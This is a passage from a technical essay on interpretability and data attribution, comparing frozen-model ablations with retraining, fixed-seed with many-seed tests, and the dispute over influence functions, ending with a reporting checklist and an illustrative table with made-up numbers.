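COAR's scores depend on the share of components switched off, just as datamodel weights depend on the size of the subsets. Suppose the margin drops by 1 only when two similar filters are both off. Like the duplicate photographs, each filter then scores 0 when switched off alone and about 0.05 under COAR with 5% of the filters off. Someone who planned to switch off the pair would underestimate the drop using either method.

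Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose which parts to switch off. Zeroing eight of the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. This is a harder test than switching off random sets, since a few badly chosen filters would have spoiled the result. Shah and colleagues caution that ablating a filter is not the same as removing it, because zeroing it pushes the network's activity away from its normal range. COAR predicts the effect of this change.

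### The same correlation against two kinds of truth

COAR's design comes from datamodels, and Ilyas worked on both. Zhang and colleagues classify both methods as linear approximations. But a datamodel must predict the outputs of newly trained networks, while COAR must predict the outputs of one network with some weights set to zero.

Running the same network twice with the same filters off gives the same margin, so COAR's noise ceiling is 1. Its score of 0.74 falls short of that ceiling entirely because of the linear form and because it is fitted to a limited number of ablations. A data attribution's score can also be lowered by variation between training runs on the same subset. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark that Vary and colleagues measured, the ceiling with five runs per subset was about 0.77, so a score of 0.74 would imply a correlation of roughly 0.96 with the true average output.

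COAR's figure also supports predictions about this network only, not about one trained from another seed or without those parts.

### Taking out layers and training again

Most of the evidence about training without a part comes from experiments on pruning, which makes networks smaller by cutting parts out.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed 16 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

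| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Meta's released model, all 32 layers | 5.8 |
| The same model with 16 layers removed, weights frozen | 599.9 |
| Xu and colleagues' own 32-layer model, 16 layers removed, then trained on 50 billion tokens | 9.41 |
| 16-layer model trained from random weights on 50 billion tokens | 10.77 |
| 16-layer model trained from random weights on 250 billion tokens | 9.01 |

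The frozen and retrained figures come from different parent models, because Xu and colleagues trained their own parent on 200 billion tokens to control the data. This difference matters little given the size of the gap. A model that never had the removed layers works well, even though the frozen result suggests that they did something irreplaceable.

This happens because other parts learn to do what the removed layers did. During training, each layer adapts to what the layers before it produce. Removing half of the layers leaves the rest with inputs they can't use until further training lets them adjust. The figure from the frozen model correctly describes how much the finished model depends on those layers, but it greatly overstates how much the training algorithm needs them.

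A test on a frozen model can also favor the wrong attribution method for someone who intends to retrain. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) paused training a small language model halfway, replaced the attention patterns of some heads with their averages, and resumed training. They compared several scores for choosing the heads. Residual cosine, a score based on the heads' outputs, better predicted how much replacing one head immediately hurt the model. But choosing the heads whose patterns varied least between inputs gave lower perplexity after further training. Some of this reversal may come from interactions between heads, since the first comparison replaced single heads and the second replaced many.

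Retraining needs a control, because more training changes a model even if nothing is removed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, studied the LayerNorm steps in GPT-2, which rescale the activity at each position by its own standard deviation. Replacing them all at once with a fixed scale ruined the model. Replacing them one by one, with some fine-tuning after each, gave the smallest GPT-2 a loss of 3.080, while a control model that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of fine-tuning reached 3.013. Removal therefore raised the loss by about 0.07, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Without the control, removal would have seemed to help, because the original model's loss was 3.101.

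The fine-tuned model also works differently inside. GPT-2 has neurons that seem to regulate its confidence through LayerNorm, and Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons are inactive in the models without LayerNorm. An ablation score for one of these neurons in the original GPT-2 would not apply to those models.

### Parts that matter only during training

The opposite can happen too: a finished network may manage without a part that **the training run needed**. Positional embeddings are a clear example. They give the attention heads information about where words are in the text. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, trained a model with half a billion parameters for 16,000 steps and dropped the embeddings at different points:

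| Positional embeddings | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Never used | 23.77 |
| Dropped after 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| Dropped after 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Kept throughout | 21.72 |

Their explanation is that the vectors for different words are nearly alike at the start of training, so a head without positional information spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier words. Gelberg and colleagues prove that useful attention patterns, such as attending to the previous word, can then develop only slowly. A trained network can infer positions without that information, because each word has access only to the words before it.

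Even so, a finished network uses the embeddings until it has had time to adapt. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that dropping the main positional encoding from a model with 120 billion parameters raised the loss by about 0.12, or 13% higher perplexity, and that the loss then recovered quickly. Removing a part from a frozen network, removing it and training further, and training without it from random weights can therefore give three different answers about the same part.

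Attention heads may also help mainly during training. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) removed almost three-quarters of the heads that read the source sentence in a translation model, and over a third of its other heads, with no noticeable loss of quality. Models trained from random weights with only the remaining heads translated worse. The paper suggests that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model has few of them.

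But a pruned model has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because it inherits all the training of its larger parent. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a pruned 16-layer model did better than one trained from random weights when each got 50 billion tokens, but worse when the new model got as many tokens as the parent and the pruned model together. A model pruned by removing heads and channels within layers kept its advantage even when total training was equal, with a perplexity of 7.97 compared with 8.82 for a new model of the same shape. Gelberg and colleagues' comparison is fair in this respect, since all four of their models trained for 16,000 steps.

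### Neuron 12 in one run is not neuron 12 in another

All these experiments removed something that the designer put there: layers, LayerNorm, positional embeddings, or a given number of heads. Averaging scores for individual neurons or heads over seeds is harder. Consider a layer of $n$ neurons that contributes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x),$$

where $w_j$ and $v_j$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $j$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. Swapping neurons 12 and 40, along with their weights, only changes the order of the sum. The network computes the same thing, and nothing in the training algorithm favours one order over another. The seed decides which neuron ends up with which job.

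Averaging effects by component number therefore loses information. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and in every run one of them detects edges and has an ablation effect of 3, while the others have no effect. Over many seeds, each neuron is the edge detector a third of the time, so each has an average effect of 1. No network has three neurons with those effects, and the averages hide the fact that every network has one edge detector with an effect of 3. Input features and training examples don't have this problem, because "income" or photograph A is the same thing in every run.

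A head's number keeps some meaning across training runs if the seed is fixed. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two language models from the same initial weights but with different training signals. Some heads already tended towards a particular attention pattern before training, and several of them were among the strongest examples of it in both trained models.

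### Finding the same part by what it does

Researchers compare models trained from different seeds by matching parts that have the same function. The best-studied of these parts is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model copy earlier text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in the text, an induction head at the next "Mrs" attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it as the next word. Researchers find induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. They then measure how strongly each head attends from a token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first.

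Training a model without a learned component such as induction heads is difficult, because if we deleted the places where they formed and trained again, they would probably form elsewhere. Şahin and colleagues instead stopped rewarding copying during training, by leaving out of the loss every token that the model could predict by copying, 31.7% of the total. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% on the attention test at some point in training, compared with one in the altered model.

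The altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%, but it could still learn a task from examples when the answer wasn't there to copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries paired with their capitals. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model, and it did better (22.1% against 15.1%) when the examples never contained the right answer. The main results come from one seed, though two further runs showed similar trends.

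This result agrees with a frozen-model test on the narrower question of copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) switched off the heads that copy single tokens, and the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. But only the training experiment gives evidence on whether a model has to develop strong induction heads before it can learn other tasks from examples.

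Researchers can also make the part unnecessary. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in copying mechanism, and the rest of the network developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The models with the mechanism also copied better. So the number of heads of a given type depends on what else the architecture provides.

Bali and colleagues looked for matching heads of every kind. They trained 26 designs of small language model, most of them 50 times with different seeds, and compared the heads' attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts. The stability of head $i$ in run $m$ is

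$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),\, A_j^{n}(p)\big),$$

where $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of run $n$. The maximum picks the best match, so the numbering doesn't matter.

In an eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that keeps weights small in a different way, made heads more stable with almost no change in perplexity. When Bali and colleagues ablated heads, unstable ones also tended to matter more in later layers, but the correlations were small and noisy.

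High stability is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem. Heads in the first and last layers also resemble the other heads in their own layer, so it is easy to find a good match in another run, and two heads can match the same one. The measure also compares only the heads' attention patterns, not their outputs. Low stability is more informative because a head at 0.70 has no close counterpart in the typical other run, at least in the same layer.

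Training runs that learn the same task may use different circuits, meaning sets of parts that work together. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a three-layer transformer that can solve a copying task with any of three circuits. The initial weights determine which one the trained network uses. The experimenters identified that circuit by rebuilding each trained network with only one circuit at a time and checking which version had the lowest error. An average over seeds would give each circuit partial credit, as it did with the two thermometers, although every run needs some circuit of this type.

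Some stability studies change the seed of the analysis but keep the model fixed. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), repeated searches for circuits in image classifiers found almost the same parts each time, with an average overlap of 0.97. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activity into simpler features, can be less consistent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features had a match under another autoencoder seed when the autoencoder had 512 features, but only 55% did when it had 32,768. Such results show how far to trust the tool on one model, but they can't show whether a newly trained model would contain the same circuits or features.

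The tester can still get an algorithm-level ablation score by averaging over a type of part. In each run, the tester applies the same functional test, switches off every head that passes, and records the effect. The result depends on the pass mark, which was 0.3 for the copying models and 0.8 in Şahin and colleagues' count. Reporting how many heads passed in each run also helps, because an average effect of 1 could mean every network relies on such heads a little or a few rely on them heavily.

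## Comparing methods without mixing the two kinds of test

One data attribution method can perfectly describe a single training run while another perfectly describes the average over runs. Which method scores higher can then depend on whether the test uses that single run or averages over many.

### Two perfect methods that trade places

Suppose a tester removes random parts of the training data and compares each method's predictions with the outputs of retrained models. For the run with seed $s$ on the remaining data $S$, write the output as

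$$f_s(S) = F(S) + e_s(S).$$

$F(S)$ is the average over seeds, and $e_s(S)$ is how far the run with seed $s$ departs from that average. As $S$ changes, $F$ has variance 1 and $e_s$ has variance 3. The departures of different seeds are uncorrelated with each other and with $F$. For a fixed seed, repeating the run on the same data gives the same $e_s(S)$, so it isn't noise.

Method A predicts the average, $F(S)$, exactly. Method B predicts the run with seed 1, $F(S) + e_1(S)$, exactly. A's predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and B's have one of √(1 + 3) = 2. Each correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

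| Test | Measured output | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-seed test on run 1 | $F + e_1$ | 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.50 | 4 / (2 × 2) = 1.00 |
| Average of many runs | $F$ | 1 / (1 × 1) = 1.00 | 1 / (2 × 1) = 0.50 |
| One fresh run | $F + e_2$ | 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.50 | 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25 |

The covariance is 1 wherever the prediction and the output share only $F$. B and run 1 also share $e_1$, which adds 3.

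Both methods get mediocre scores on the fresh run, although each does its own job perfectly. A scores 0.50 on both run 1 and the fresh run because it contains nothing specific to either, while B drops from 1.00 to 0.25. To check any method for such a drop, a tester can run the fixed-seed test on the run that the attribution scores came from, then on a run with another seed. If the two results are equal, the method probably hasn't captured anything specific to the first run.

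Averaging B over seeds makes it a better explanation of the training algorithm but a worse explanation of run 1. If an engineer builds B for 12 different seeds and averages the predictions, the average has variance 1 + 3/12 = 1.25 and correlation 1/√1.25 = 0.89 with $F$. Its covariance with run 1's output is also 1.25, so the correlation with that output falls from 1.00 to 1.25 / (√1.25 × 2) = 0.56.

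Two versions of B for different seeds have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, though both are perfect. That low correlation isn't a fault for someone auditing run 1, although some researchers would count it against B. *f-INE* (2025) measures how much the sets of examples a method selects overlap between training runs, and warns that deleting data that looked unimportant in one run may hurt later runs. The warning is right for someone who is about to retrain. But a test that rewards consistency will favour A whether the question is about one trained model or the training algorithm.

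The variance of 3 is close to the ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, but the two aren't quite comparable. A seed may raise the output by the same amount on every subset. This offset counts as noise when every subset gets its own seeds, as in their CIFAR-10 runs, but it has no effect on a fixed-seed test because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. The ratio relevant to a fixed-seed test is therefore probably lower. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, they removed the offset and measured a ratio of 0.39. At that ratio, A would score 1/√1.39 = 0.85 on the fixed-seed test, so mixing up the two questions would matter much less.

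Their noise ceiling also assumes that the test runs share no seeds with the models behind the attribution. This assumption fails for B on run 1. B scores 1.00 there, although the ceiling for one run per subset is 0.50, so a score well above the ceiling is a sign of a shared seed.

Feature attributions can change places too, as when methods that looked good in a deletion test did worse than random under ROAR.

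### The dispute over influence functions

Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether influence functions work on neural networks. Much of the disagreement arises because they used "retraining" to mean different things in different experiments.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from statistics to modern machine learning. At the minimum of the average loss over $n$ training examples, the gradient is zero. Taking out example $z$ leaves a gradient of $-\nabla L(z)/n$ at that point. One Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix $H$, then moves the parameters by about $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)/n$. The loss on a test example therefore changes by about

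$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that there is only one.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on MNIST handwritten digits. For a logistic regression, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then repeated the test on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not fully converged after 500,000 steps. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

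The caption presents both checks as leave-one-out retraining, but for the network, Koh and Liang started from the finished weights and trained for 30,000 more steps. For a network, this may not give the same result as retraining from scratch.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, extended the check to larger networks. For each test image they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and they also retrained from the finished weights, for 6% of the original number of steps. These are the correlations for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights):

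| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The results also depended heavily on the test image. For LeNet on MNIST, the correlation was 0.83 for the image with the highest loss and 0.28 for one with a median loss. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, removing weight decay lowered the rank correlation for a tiny network from 0.97 to 0.51.

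On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted the retraining as much as the estimates. When they trained the model for two more epochs with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. They note that changes of this size can outweigh the effect of removing one picture out of 1.2 million. They also saw high variability among the retrained results, which can lower the correlation, whereas an equal shift in every retrained copy would not.

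The evidence for fragility, like the earlier evidence for accuracy, came from a test close to the finished weights. Basu and colleagues defended this shortcut by comparing it with retraining from scratch, and found similar parameters and correlations.

Retraining from scratch and training the finished model further can give different results, even without any randomness. Suppose a model has parameters $a$ and $b$ and outputs $a$. One training example has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(a+b-2)^2$ and another has $\frac{1}{2}(a-b)^2$. Training starts at (2, 0) and ends at (1, 1), the only point where both losses are zero. If we remove the second example, every point with $a + b = 2$ is a minimum. Retraining from the original start then stays at (2, 0), which changes the output from 1 to 2, while training further from the finished weights stays at (1, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The influence formula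 also gives a change of 0, because the removed example has zero gradient at (1, 1).

### A local response near the trained weights

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of them are differences between questions:

- The formula describes a change from the finished weights, while leave-one-out retraining starts from the initial ones.
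- Users add a damping term to make the curvature matrix invertible, and this has the same effect as penalising movement away from the finished weights.
- Training usually stops early, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the removed example.

The other two are errors in the usual sense, one from using a straight-line approximation and the other from solving a large system of equations inexactly. The first three were the main source of the difference in every kind of neural network they tested. For logistic regression, all five were small.

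Bae and colleagues then define the question that influence functions do answer, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z; \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta^s$ are the finished weights, and the Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for training example $i$ has moved. The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data where they were. The second pushes up the loss on the removed example, with $\epsilon = 1/N$ for a full removal. The third keeps the weights close to the finished ones. When $\epsilon = 0$, the finished weights minimize the objective by construction, even if training stopped early.

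To compare the targets, they removed 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time and correlated the influence estimates with three versions of the change in test loss. These are the results on MNIST:

| Network | Retrained from the same initial weights | Retrained from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
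| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero. Most of the figures in the two retraining columns are below that, so they don't show which kind of retraining the estimates match better. The design also differs from the earlier ones. Koh and Liang, like Basu and colleagues, tested the most influential examples, whereas a randomly chosen example usually has a tiny effect that is hard to separate from the effects of the rest of the training. In one experiment, Basu and colleagues found much lower correlations when they tested less influential examples.

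The high figures for the PBRF are not very surprising, because the usual damped formula is the exact derivative of the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$. The agreement therefore shows that the straight-line approximation and the equation solver work well, but not that the PBRF measures what an auditor wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that it serves many of the same purposes as retraining, such as finding mislabelled examples. But it can't show what the model would have been like if it had been trained without a given example, as the model with parameters $a$ and $b$ illustrates.

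### What later work changed

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with networks of different widths and depths. Neither width nor depth had a significant effect on accuracy. Basu and colleagues had reported that they did, but without running statistical tests. Larger networks again did badly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where only a small fully connected network gave a significant correlation.

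Epifano and colleagues also tracked the test loss during retraining. It jumped sharply for an MNIST network, which suggests that the weights had left the minimum where the formula applies. They conclude that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility. That is plausible, but a user who plans to train the model further will see the same jumps, so the formula will still fail for that user.

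Many researchers now accept the reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) takes the PBRF as the target for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still justifies its formula the same way. Wei and colleagues instead used further training as the standard and found much weaker agreement, especially on images and text. Both targets concern the finished model, but the same method can do well on one and poorly on the other, so "tested locally" is too vague a description.

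Influence functions also have some use for predicting the results of retraining from scratch, since EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.464 on the Wikipedia benchmark. That test removes half the data and averages over runs, whereas the failures in this dispute concern single examples measured in single runs.

MAGIC uses a derivative to predict the results of fixed-seed retraining almost perfectly. This suggests that the older methods failed at that task because they used only the curvature around the final weights, not because derivatives can't predict retraining accurately. Ilyas and Engstrom call their derivative an influence function too, so the term now refers to two different quantities.

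*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) draws the general lesson that researchers have to say what they are approximating before asking how accurate the approximation is.

### Is the fixed-seed comparison fair to TRAK and EK-FAC?

In the fixed-seed test on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods scored about 0.25. TRAK was in the same position there as method A, which scores only 0.50 on run 1 despite being perfect.

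For this to explain the whole gap, the run-specific variance would have to be 15 times the shared variance, which would lower the noise ceiling for one run, $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$, to 0.25. Vary and colleagues measured a ratio of 3.43, which would put the ceiling at 0.48, and the older methods would still reach only about half of that. However, they removed half the data, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1%, so the true ceiling could be higher or lower.

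Some evidence suggests this limit can be very low. In the small language models that Lee and colleagues trained, scores from different runs had correlations of at most 0.09. If those scores had been accurate, a perfect predictor of the average would have reached a correlation of at most √0.09 = 0.30 on any one run. But errors in the scores also lower the correlation between runs, so 0.30 understates the limit.

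The mismatch is a less convincing explanation for the Gemma-2B result, where the older methods did no better than guessing. This kind of mismatch lowers a good method's score proportionally but doesn't reduce it to zero. The Gemma-2B runs also started from the same pretrained weights, which usually makes them more alike.

The appendix on baselines outlines TRAK and EK-FAC and refers to the original papers for more, but it doesn't give the number of models averaged or their seeds. This matters because a version of EK-FAC computed on the tested model could contain some information about that run, while an average over many models would lose most of it. For method B, averaging over 12 seeds cut the score on its own run from 1.00 to 0.56. A fairer comparison would include two versions of each older method, one computed on the tested model alone and one averaged over seeds.

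Ilyas and Engstrom defend the setting on the grounds that people often want to know about a specific model and use TRAK and EK-FAC for that purpose. Both points are true, so the 0.25 matters to anyone who uses the methods this way, whatever they were designed for.

They also argue that predicting a single run is the harder problem. A perfect single-run method also answers the algorithm-level question once averaged over seeds, but nobody can turn a perfect predictor of the average into a predictor of one run. This argument holds for perfect methods, but MAGIC loses accuracy as more data is removed, and the standard LDS removes half the data. Averaging over seeds doesn't correct an error that the straight-line approximation makes in every run. Averaging also takes a lot of computation. Each seed needs three to five times as much as training the model once, so 12 seeds need as much as 36 to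 60 trainings for each test output.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that MAGIC is better at explaining one run from a smooth training routine. It doesn't show which method to use when choosing the next training set. To find out, a tester would average MAGIC's scores over seeds and compare them with TRAK's on the average output of many new runs, removing the same share of data for both.

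### What to report

Most of these disputes would have been shorter if each paper had stated its counterfactual in full. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for feature attributions, so that readers know the assumptions behind the scores. The test needs a description of its own:

1. State the removal: what the tester took out, how much, how they chose it, and what they put in its place. Random examples and highly influential ones can give very different results.
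2. State what the tester refitted and from which starting point. "Retrained" could mean 30,000 more steps from the finished weights or a new run from random ones.
3. List the random choices that stayed fixed, such as initial weights, batch order and dropout, and say whether the attribution and the test share any seeds.
4. Give the number of removals, the number of runs per removal and the number of models behind each attribution.
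5. Report the noise ceiling next to the score, or correct for it. With Vary and colleagues' correction, halving the error takes about four times as many trainings. With plain averaging, even with the best split between subsets and runs, their bound implies about eight times as many.
6. Include a baseline that ignores the model. For data attribution, this could be the similarity between raw images. Koh and Liang tried something close to this on pictures of ones and sevens, and it rated every training image of the same digit as helpful, although many were harmful.
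7. Run both kinds of test if the paper makes claims about both the model and the training algorithm.

A correlation can also hide errors in size. Epifano and colleagues show two plots that both have a rank correlation of 0.85, although the estimates match the true changes in one and deviate a lot in the other. If users will rely on the size of the effects, the report should also include the prediction error.

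For models that generate their own training data, the comparison also needs to record whether each test kept the original data or let the altered model collect new data. Rege gives the example of a program that chooses between two options, observes a reward, updates itself and chooses again. If we reduce the weight of the first reward, the program may choose differently the second time. Rege shows that the effect of this change when the tester keeps the original second observation can have the opposite sign from the effect when the altered program collects a new one.

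This example report, with made-up numbers, compares a method that differentiates through the deployed model's run ("run derivative") with influence estimates averaged over 20 models ("averaged influence").

| Item | Fixed-seed test | Many-seed test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the deployed model owes to its data | What new models would owe to the same data |
| Removal | Random 5% of 50,000 photographs, by setting their weight to zero | The same |
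| Refitted | All weights, from the original initial weights | All weights, from new random weights |
| Held fixed | Initial weights, batch order, dropout | Nothing |
| Seeds shared with the attribution | Yes, for the run derivative only | None |
| Removals × runs | 100 × 1 | 100 × 5 |
| Output | Margin on 200 test photographs | The same |
| Ceiling for any method | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Ceiling for a predictor of the average | 0.50 | 0.79 |
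| Run derivative | 0.94 | 0.37 (corrected: 0.47) |
| Averaged influence | 0.40 | 0.63 (corrected: 0.80) |
| Similarity of raw photographs | 0.10 | 0.16 (corrected: 0.20) |

The scores are ordinary correlations averaged over the test photographs, and the run-specific variance is again three times the shared variance. With five runs per removal, the ceiling is therefore 1/√(1 + 3/5) = 0.79, and each corrected score is the raw score divided by 0.79.

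Because both tests use the same 100 removals, the tester can estimate the ceiling of 0.50 without further training. The tester averages the five new runs for each removal and correlates these averages with the fixed-seed outputs. The correlation is 0.40, and dividing it by 0.79 to correct for the noise in the five runs gives 0.50. The averaged influence scores also reach 0.40 on the fixed-seed test, which is 80% of the highest score any predictor of the average could achieve there. A reader who saw only 0.40 next to 0.94 could not know this.
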